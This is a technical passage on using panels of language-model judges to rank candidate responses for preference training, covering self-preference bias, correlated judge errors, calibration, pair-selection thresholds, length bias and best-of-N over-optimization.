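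A family-balanced panel, with one judge from each candidate's family, spreads the advantage instead. Given the lifts in *Who Judges Matters*, a four-judge panel would raise the scores of Gemma's answers by a quarter of 8.4 points, or 2.1, and those of Llama's by a quarter of 3.4, or about 0.9. Gemma would keep an advantage of about 1.2 points over Llama, much less than a Gemma judge alone would give it. The balance works only if every candidate's family has a judge on the panel, and including a weak judge may reduce accuracy more than it improves fairness.

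### Hiding and disguising authorship

Hiding the generators' names is easy, but it does little about a preference for familiar writing. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the medical questions, with each answer labelled with its model's name. The average gain was 1.15 places with the names shown and 1.24 with them hidden. Removing the marking criteria made no real difference either.

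Telling a judge that an answer is its own affects the score it gives. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one as either the judge's own or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When the team repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.1.

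The difference between these two studies may come from the wording of the labels. The label "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies an answer as the judge's own only if the judge recognises the name, whereas "your own selection" is explicit. The risk is greatest in pipelines where a model answers, criticises and revises in one conversation, because the conversation shows that the answer is the model's own. Sending the answer to the judge in a new conversation, with no mention of its author, avoids this. Putting the same label on every candidate might also cancel the effect, but it has no advantage over leaving the labels off.

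Disguising the writing goes a step further. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that replacing just two words with synonyms made judges (*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, 2025)

 less able to recognise their own answers and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on reading-comprehension questions with their control. Two of the three judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers, so they had no self-preference for the synonyms to remove. The third, Llama 4 Scout, had an excess of 6.5 points. Some of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably has another cause.

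Rewriting whole answers has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style. When that style was humorous, the measured bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72B version. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model strip the style from students' answers, which cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting worked nearly as well, and changing only the wording did less. On comparisons that people had labelled, paraphrasing didn't help.

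A developer who tries it should show the judges the rewritten candidates but train on the originals, so that the student doesn't pick up the rewriter's style. Rewriting the four winter candidates takes only four extra calls. However, the rewriter may also change the content. If it corrected C's claim about the Earth's distance from the Sun, the judges would approve the corrected explanation, but the student would be trained on the original one.

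### Measuring the preference and subtracting it

The comparisons that people had labelled also allowed Li and colleagues to test other remedies. In each pair, one response came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's relatives or from GPT-4 itself, and GPT-4 was the judge. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related response when people preferred the other one, minus how often it made the opposite mistake:

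| Remedy | Excess errors in favour of the related response |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A different prompt, to counter the bias | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased responses | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Written reasoning helped slightly here. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends written reasoning and larger judges, but Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning increased self-preference in Qwen models. Their results for large judges also give reason to be cautious about using larger judges.

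Calibration was the only remedy that made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of examples, then adjusts later verdicts to correct for it. Suppose judge A is estimated to add 0.8 to its own answers on the log-odds scale. If A then prefers its own explanation of winter to B's by 0.5, the corrected value is −0.3, and B wins. The correction assumes the bias is about the same size on new instructions, so a developer who mixes mathematics with creative writing should estimate it separately for each.

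Human labels for the separate set cost money, but a few hundred pairs may be enough for a rough estimate. Without labels, a developer can use the pipeline's existing rankings to compare each judge's verdicts on its own family's answers with the other judges' verdicts on the same answers. A large gap is a reason to exclude that judge or give it less weight, although it doesn't show whether the judge or the rest of the panel is more accurate.

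## Correlated errors among judges

When A and B are not allowed to rank their own answers, the winter panel unanimously ranks C first, even though C is wrong. The usual argument for panels implies that unanimous mistakes should be very rare.

That argument goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 97% with 21. When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a nine-judge panel is right only 27% of the time.

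Judges' errors can be correlated even when no judge sees another's verdict, because shared difficulty is enough to link them. Suppose that half of the comparisons are easy and each judge gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each judge gets 45% right. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine gets nearly all the easy comparisons right but only 38% of the hard ones, for a total of 69%, which is slightly worse than a single judge.

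### How many judges a panel is worth

The correlation r between two judges' errors measures how far they err on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Suppose that each of k judges gives a score with an error of variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The sum of the k errors contains k variances of s² and k(k−1) covariances of rs², so the variance of the average is

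$$
\frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\,r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).
$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. For m independent judges the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would average out error as well as the actual panel:

$$
k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}
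$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 21 | 7.00 | 4.20 | 2.38 |
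| No limit | 10.00 | 5.00 | 2.56 |

If each judge's score is typically off by 1 point, the average of nine independent scores is off by about 0.33. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average is off by 0.68, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 0.63.

Some shared errors don't affect a ranking. If all the judges score every candidate a point too high, the extra point cancels when they compare B with C. A shared preference for smooth prose doesn't cancel, because it raises C's score but not B's. A developer should therefore measure r on the differences between candidates' scores, or on pairwise verdicts, because raw scores also contain the errors that cancel.

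### Nine judges that count as two

The figure of 0.391 comes from a test of real judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave a reading task to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. 100 people had labelled each item, and the answer that most people gave counted as correct. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, balancing items on which people mostly agreed with items on which they were divided.

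Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. This is the test closest to ranking candidates.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
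| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column shows a simulation in which each judge keeps its own pattern of errors but votes independently of the others. The actual panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one. The actual panel barely matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse than the best judge on the other three datasets.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. All nine were right on 290 items, so they were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those.

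Some of the 51 errors are defensible readings, since 35% of the human annotators, on average, had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. The number was even lower on RewardBench, where the answers don't depend on a vote among annotators.

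Kohli also tested whether difficulty could explain the correlation, as it does in the example of easy and hard comparisons. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may be hard for language models in general. The test therefore can't distinguish a misconception the models share from a kind of question that is hard for all of them, though either one reduces the panel's accuracy.

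Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature barely changed the effective number, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Written reasoning reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On MNLI, dropping any one of six of the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched Claude's, raised it most, by 1.3 points.

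More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%, while the Dawid–Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the best result from any method that worked consistently. Weights chosen to offset the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI panel less accurate than a simple majority vote.

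The judges in that test are no longer the strongest models, but newer ones share errors too. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the three reading tasks with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By the same formula, the 32 judges counted as 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 on the three tasks.

Li and colleagues also compared the judges' votes with the spread of human opinion, which matters when a question has no single right answer. If 60 of 100 people chose one label and 40 another, an ideal panel would split the same way. The 32 models' votes came about as close to the human proportions as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would. Extrapolation suggests that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

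### Which models make the same mistakes

Models outside these panels also make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

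More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different developers chose the same wrong option an estimated 60% of the time. The estimate rose to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer added 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points, sharing a base architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.

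Errors in the answer key could account for part of the rise in error correlation with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Even so, the result is a concern for developers, because a panel of the best available judges may well share the same remaining weaknesses.

A judge also tends to accept mistakes that it shares with the models it grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, that model overrated nearly all the less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers correct wherever it had made the same errors. In the winter example, E has no reason to mark C down if E would have given the same explanation, and adding a second judge helps only if that judge would recognize the error.

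Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%. Three other models also beat the majority. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

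The vote lost partly because of correlation and partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, counted as much as the strongest. Manrique and colleagues note that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the correct answers are present in the group but voting can't recover them. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

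Choosing judges from different families had only a small effect in Kohli's panel. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within the two families that supplied two judges each, and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek, all from different families. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. It is reasonable to guess that judges from different developers will make different errors, but measuring the errors is more reliable.

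### When two judges approve the same false claim

A correlation is hard to translate into the number of bad answers that slip through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure that number directly. They define false agreement as two models both accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

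$$
P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .
$$

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both judges. If the first judge also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% pass both. In a dataset with 10,000 false claims, 50 would pass in the first case and 500 in the second. If the correlation between the judges' errors were 0.36, about 285 would pass.

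The formula also shows why a more diverse pair isn't necessarily safer. Suppose the developer replaces the better judge with one from another family. The correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the new judge accepts 8% of false claims while the old one accepted 5%, so false agreement stays at 2.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. For this comparison they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than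 whether the two models shared a family. The results may differ for written verdicts, which most pipelines use.

Measuring false agreement requires labels, but a contradiction check can give a minimum without them. The developer pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both judges about each statement separately. If both judges accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, though the developer doesn't know which it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs where this happens the consistency floor.

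Suppose two judges check 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the check certifies 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both reject the true statement. Each judge has then accepted one statement and rejected the other, as a judge who knew the answer would.

The check could easily miss the winter panel's mistake. If A and E both accept that the tilt makes winter cold by moving that half of the planet away from the Sun, and both reject the opposite statement, the check finds nothing. Swapping the order of two candidates can also miss a shared error. If both judges pick whichever of B and C comes first, each contradicts itself when the order changes, and each is wrong in one order unless the answers are equally good. But if both pick C in both orders, they pass even if B is better.

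On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The contradiction check guaranteed a minimum of only 2% to 11%. A low minimum therefore doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the paired statements aren't true opposites.

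Disagreement between judges can show that at least one of them is making errors, even without an answer key. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) compared GPT-4's verdicts on 25 pairs of answers with those of a group of human graders. The counts of verdicts alone were enough to show that GPT-4 and the group couldn't both be right more than half the time on every type of verdict, but not which one fell short. If two judges agree on everything, this kind of calculation can't rule out that both are perfect or that both are wrong.

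### The case for panels

The strongest results against panels compare them with the best single judge, which a developer can identify only with labelled examples. Panels do well against an average judge. The nine judges in Kohli's MNLI test averaged 67.5% accuracy, 4.5 points below their majority vote. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, almost 10 points below theirs. The best judge also changed with the task, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so a developer who chose one by reputation could easily have chosen the wrong one.

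Panels sometimes beat their best member as well. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel's verdicts with human ones. The task was to decide whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The figures are Cohen's kappas:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
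|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. It was only slightly better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it scored lower than Haiku. GPT-4 was also held back by its prompt, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. Voting probably didn't hurt the panel because its three small models were about equally good. But on SNLI, Claude was so much better than the other judges that their votes mostly diluted its own.

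A newer result seems to contradict Kohli's more directly. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, to check synthetic labels for 12,726 products. Each judge decided whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet the majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better.

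Part of that success comes from how the researchers set the final labels. They accepted the original synthetic label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. The panel was automatically counted as right on those products, and any judge that dissented was counted as wrong, even if it was right. An expert's audit of 400 accepted labels implies that about 2.4% of them were wrong, which would lower the panel's score to about 93%. The best model family scored 93% before this correction, which could raise or lower its score. The panel was clearly better than most of its members, but it's uncertain whether it beat the best one.

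Even without that problem, a low effective number doesn't rule out a useful majority vote. In the example of easy and hard comparisons, the nine judges' errors have a correlation of 0.30, so they count as 2.7 independent judges, and voting gains nothing. Suppose instead that the same nine judges, each right 70% of the time, all copy one verdict on 30% of comparisons and vote independently on the rest. The correlation and the effective number are the same as before, but the majority is now right 84% of the time. Voting corrects only the mistakes that a minority of judges make, and the effective number doesn't separate these from the mistakes that most judges make. It describes how much noise remains in an averaged score, but the accuracy of a majority vote has to be measured on labeled data.

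Scarinci and colleagues also found that three model families with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of products, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This somewhat supports choosing different families rather than varying the prompt, although the panels' members may also have differed in accuracy.

### What modelling the correlation can do

Some aggregation methods try to account for dependence between judges. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time, but three of them always give the same verdict. Those three decide every vote, so the majority is right 70% of the time. Counting them as one judge leaves three independent votes, and the majority is then right 78% of the time.

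*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows when correcting for correlated errors is necessary. Weighted voting is enough if judges err independently. If hidden factors influence several judges, or if the judges strongly tend to agree, a majority vote can do worse than the best possible rule.

*CARE* (2026) models hidden factors of this kind, such as a preference for long or formal answers, and tries to separate them from quality. According to Kohli, an earlier version reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. The gain will depend on how the judges' errors overlap. A method can discount a few judges that are near-copies of each other, but if every judge has the same weakness to about the same degree, it has no better-informed vote to weight more heavily.

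The winter panel is in the second position, so separating quality from fluency would take outside information, such as a measure of style or a set of labelled answers.

### When a panel is worth its cost

The first few judges provide most of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.391, going from three judges to nine raises the effective number of judges from 1.68 to 2.18 and triples the number of calls. Comparing the four winter candidates in pairs, in both orders, takes 108 calls per instruction instead of 36. A developer who currently judges each pair in only one order would probably gain more by adding the second order than by adding judges.

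A panel of three to five judges is a sensible default for a developer without labels, since it protects against an unlucky choice of a single judge. Panels work best with cheap models of similar accuracy. If labels show that one judge is clearly better than the rest, using it alone is cheaper and more accurate, provided it isn't one of the generators or closely related to one.

Labels for this purpose needn't cost much. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300 items. At Lambert's figure of a dollar or more per human label, 300 labelled comparisons would have a one-time cost of at least $300. The same labels would show which judge is best and which judges err together.

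They can also help a developer choose the panel's members. Li and colleagues tested all 201,376 five-judge panels from their 32 models on each of four tasks, and all 3.4 million seven-judge panels. The panel of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Usually, a strong judge whose errors duplicated another's was replaced with a weaker one that made different errors. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. With only 300 labels, a search through thousands of panels would mostly find ones that scored well by chance, so a developer should compare a handful and test the winner on fresh examples.

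Split verdicts show where human attention will help most. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert review only the 1,416 products on which the panel contradicted the synthetic label, and about two thirds of those labels were wrong.

Unanimity is harder to interpret. If nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all choose the same one of two answers, they should be wrong about once in 2,000 cases. Kohli's judges were wrong in 29 of 319 such cases. In the product audit, the expert checked 100 unanimous labels and overturned none, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this contrast. A judge checking a colour has the evidence in its input, so its mistakes are mostly slips, and 21 judges rarely make the same slip. A judge assessing an explanation of winter relies on its training, from which it may have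 learned the same misconception as the others.

Unanimous approval therefore deserves least trust when an answer depends on facts that aren't in the prompt, when the mistake is common, or when the wrong answer is better written than the right ones. Ranking adds to the risk because it picks the answer the judges like most from a pool, even if they all like it for the same mistaken reason. C meets all of these conditions, and a developer who sends only split verdicts to a human reader would never find it. Human readers should also check some unanimous verdicts chosen at random. If they find no errors in 300 of them, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

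## Choosing which ranked responses to train on

A ranking of four candidates contains six possible preference pairs, and most pipelines train on only one of them. Suppose that a judge scores winter candidates A to D 7, 8, 9 and 4 out of 10. The common selection rules keep different parts of this result:

| Rule | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Top response, for SFT | C alone |
| Best against worst | C over D |
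| Best against a random loser | C over A, B or D, with equal chances |
| Every pair with a gap of at least 2 | C over A, C over D, B over D and A over D |

Developers often combine these rules, and most skip a prompt when all its responses tie. In one experiment, for example, *BEACON* (2025) had a model write 16 responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, unless all 16 had the same score.

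When a judge gives each response several scores, the pipeline also needs a rule for deciding which response is best. *MINT* (2026) ranks responses by the lower of their two scores, breaks ties by the sum, and drops a pair of responses if their lower scores are too close. A response with 10 for style and 4 for accuracy then ranks below one with 6 for each, even though the first has a higher average. This rule wouldn't help with C, because no judge marked it down for accuracy.

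### Thresholds in LLM-jp-4

Liu and colleagues paired the best response to each prompt with the worst to train LLM-jp-4. After SFT, the student wrote four responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, and one judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The team kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the two scores differed by at least 2, and neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. If several responses shared the lowest score, the team used up to two of them as rejected responses.

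The minimum top score keeps the student from learning to prefer a bad answer to a terrible one. The minimum gap removes pairs whose order could easily be due to noise, and the length limit keeps the student from learning to judge answers by their length. The pair that ranks C over D passes the first two tests. But if C has 130 tokens and D has 45, the pair fails the third, so the student never sees C's mistake, only because D is so much shorter.

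The team was stricter with the SFT data. For most prompts, gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and the answer, then graded them on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The team kept only examples with full marks on all five. Of 50,000 prompts from one mathematics dataset, between 27,040 and 35,774 passed this filter and two simpler ones, depending on how much reasoning the model had to write.

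Self-preference may bias these grades, because the model graded its own work. The DPO stage has a milder version of this problem, because the judge scored students that had learned from its writing. All four candidates came from the same student, so a bias that raised all their scores equally would not change their ranking. But the judge could still score a candidate higher for sounding more like gpt-oss-120b.

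### A wrong assumption in CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* also sampled four candidates per prompt, at temperature 0.7, but tried to make two of them better than the others. It generated two with a plain system prompt and two with a version that asked for extremely detailed answers, and labelled the detailed pair as better in advance.

The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated the plain candidates above the detailed ones, which the developers had assumed were better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain candidates averaged 3.25 out of 5 and the detailed ones 2.79. The plain candidates won on 54.2% of prompts, the detailed ones won on 19.9%, and the rest were ties. One reason may be that the request for detail led the model to write out less of its reasoning, since the detailed candidates averaged only 1.71 for complete reasoning, against 3.02 for the plain ones. If the developers had trained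 on their assumed labels, nearly three quarters of the labels on pairs that weren't ties would have contradicted the judge's ratings. When a rule assigns labels without a judge, a sample of those labels therefore needs to be checked before training.

The developers switched to a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. The chosen response had to score at least 1.0 higher on this composite than the rejected one and have the longer final answer.

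The pairs fixed the problem they targeted. After SFT, the smaller model had left its reasoning empty in 64.5% of responses. After DPO, it wrote out its reasoning on all eight test prompts, and its benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2. But the benchmark required replies containing only the letter of the answer, and the share that complied fell from 70% after SFT to 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, 29 of the larger model's 84 replies didn't start with a letter, and its score fell from 89 to 77. The developers blame the selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions.

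### Why students pick up length so easily

A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows how a side effect like this arises. It uses a simplified student whose preferences are a weighted sum of a response's features. Let v be the weights that the student has learned so far, and δ the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. A training step on one pair changes v by

$$
\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v^{\top}\delta)\;\delta,
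$$

where η is the learning rate. At the start v is zero and σ is ½ for every pair, so the student moves along each feature in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose the response the judge chooses is longer in every pair, more accurate in 70% of pairs and less accurate in the other 30%. If each difference counts as +1 or −1, the average is 1 for length and 0.4 for accuracy (0.7 − 0.3). The student therefore at first moves 2.5 times as far towards longer responses as towards more accurate ones.

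*Olmo 3* (2025) limited the length difference between the chosen and rejected responses in chat pairs to 100 tokens, after finding that the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs. The limit lowered scores on mathematics, where long answers help, but the model did better after the later reinforcement learning stage.

A limit on the difference in tokens and a limit on the length ratio reject different pairs. C over D differs by 85 tokens, so it passes Olmo 3's token limit but fails LLM-jp-4's ratio limit. A pair with 1,000 and 1,400 tokens fails Olmo 3's limit but passes LLM-jp-4's. Under either limit, the chosen response could still be slightly longer every time, so a developer should also check how often it is longer. If it is longer in about half of the pairs, the student can learn little from length.

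### Why the winner looks better than it is

The top-scoring response is usually a good one whose score was also raised by the judge's error. Suppose that the true quality of a generator's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

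The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's expected score is 1.03 × 1.41, or 1.46. Half of the variance in the scores is error, which means that half of the winner's high score is error too. Its expected true quality is 0.73. For N candidates and an error variance of v,

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = m_N\sqrt{1+v}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+v}},
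$$

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Averaging several judges' scores reduces v, though correlated errors limit the reduction. With four candidates, the figures are:

| Judges | Error variance | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Nine, with an error correlation of 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| Nine, with independent errors | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
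| A perfect judge | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The average score of the selected responses is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's quality. Rescoring those responses with a new judge gives a fairer figure, but only if the new judge makes different mistakes. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the new judge's scores for the selected responses will average 1.01, still well above 0.73.

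Real judges can do much worse than the one in this example, which achieves 71% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would achieve. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 achieved only 21% of that improvement on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

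GPT-5 looked more capable on the usual check, where its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset. But much of that correlation came from recognising which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help with choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Under the normal model, that would recover 27% of the possible improvement, and ties probably account for some of the remaining shortfall. The reference scores may also contain errors, and the choice was hard because three of the four responses came from the same model.

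Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested panels of judges on school mathematics, where the correct answer is known. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each question. On 120 test questions, a perfect judge would have found a correct answer 36.7% of the time, while choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges found one 10.0% of the time. Panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. None of five more elaborate rules, including taking the lowest score and weighting the judges by how their errors overlap, was clearly better than the plain average. Only 3% of the model's attempts were correct, so finding a correct answer was unusually difficult.

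### How far selection moves the data

Selection also changes how often the student trains on each response. If a response outscores a share u of the generator's possible responses, picking the highest-scoring of N candidates makes it N·u^(N−1) times as common in the training data as it would be without selection. With four candidates, the generator's highest-scoring possible response becomes four times as common, a median response becomes half as common, and a response at the 25th percentile becomes one-sixteenth as common.

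The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarises this shift. It is the average, over the winners, of the logarithm of that ratio:

$$
D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}
$$

The divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, is 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 4.30 for 200. A small value suggests that a student trained on its own top-ranked responses will keep most of its existing abilities.

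Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can give just two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. The best of four is good 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same response twice, as with most long answers.

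The bound applies when the candidates are all samples from one model. If four different models each write one candidate, the winner may be far from anything the student would write, even if the selection is mild. DPO can also move a student further from where it started than SFT on the same winners, because it pushes the student away from the rejected responses.

### When harder selection makes answers worse

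In the normal model, choosing the best response from more candidates always raises the winner's expected true quality. With one judge and 16 candidates, that quality is 1.25, which is higher than with nine independent judges and four candidates. But the model assumes that the judge's largest errors are no more extreme than the largest differences in quality, which isn't true of a judge with a blind spot.

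Suppose a judge scores 98% of responses perfectly. The other 2% contain a fluent mistake like C's. Their true quality is −2, but the judge gives them 4, higher than almost any sound response.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the mistake | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.81 | 0.91 |
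| 16 | 28% | 2.38 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 3.80 | −1.40 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at around eight candidates and then falls sharply. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that a flawed score improves at the expense of the quality it is supposed to measure.

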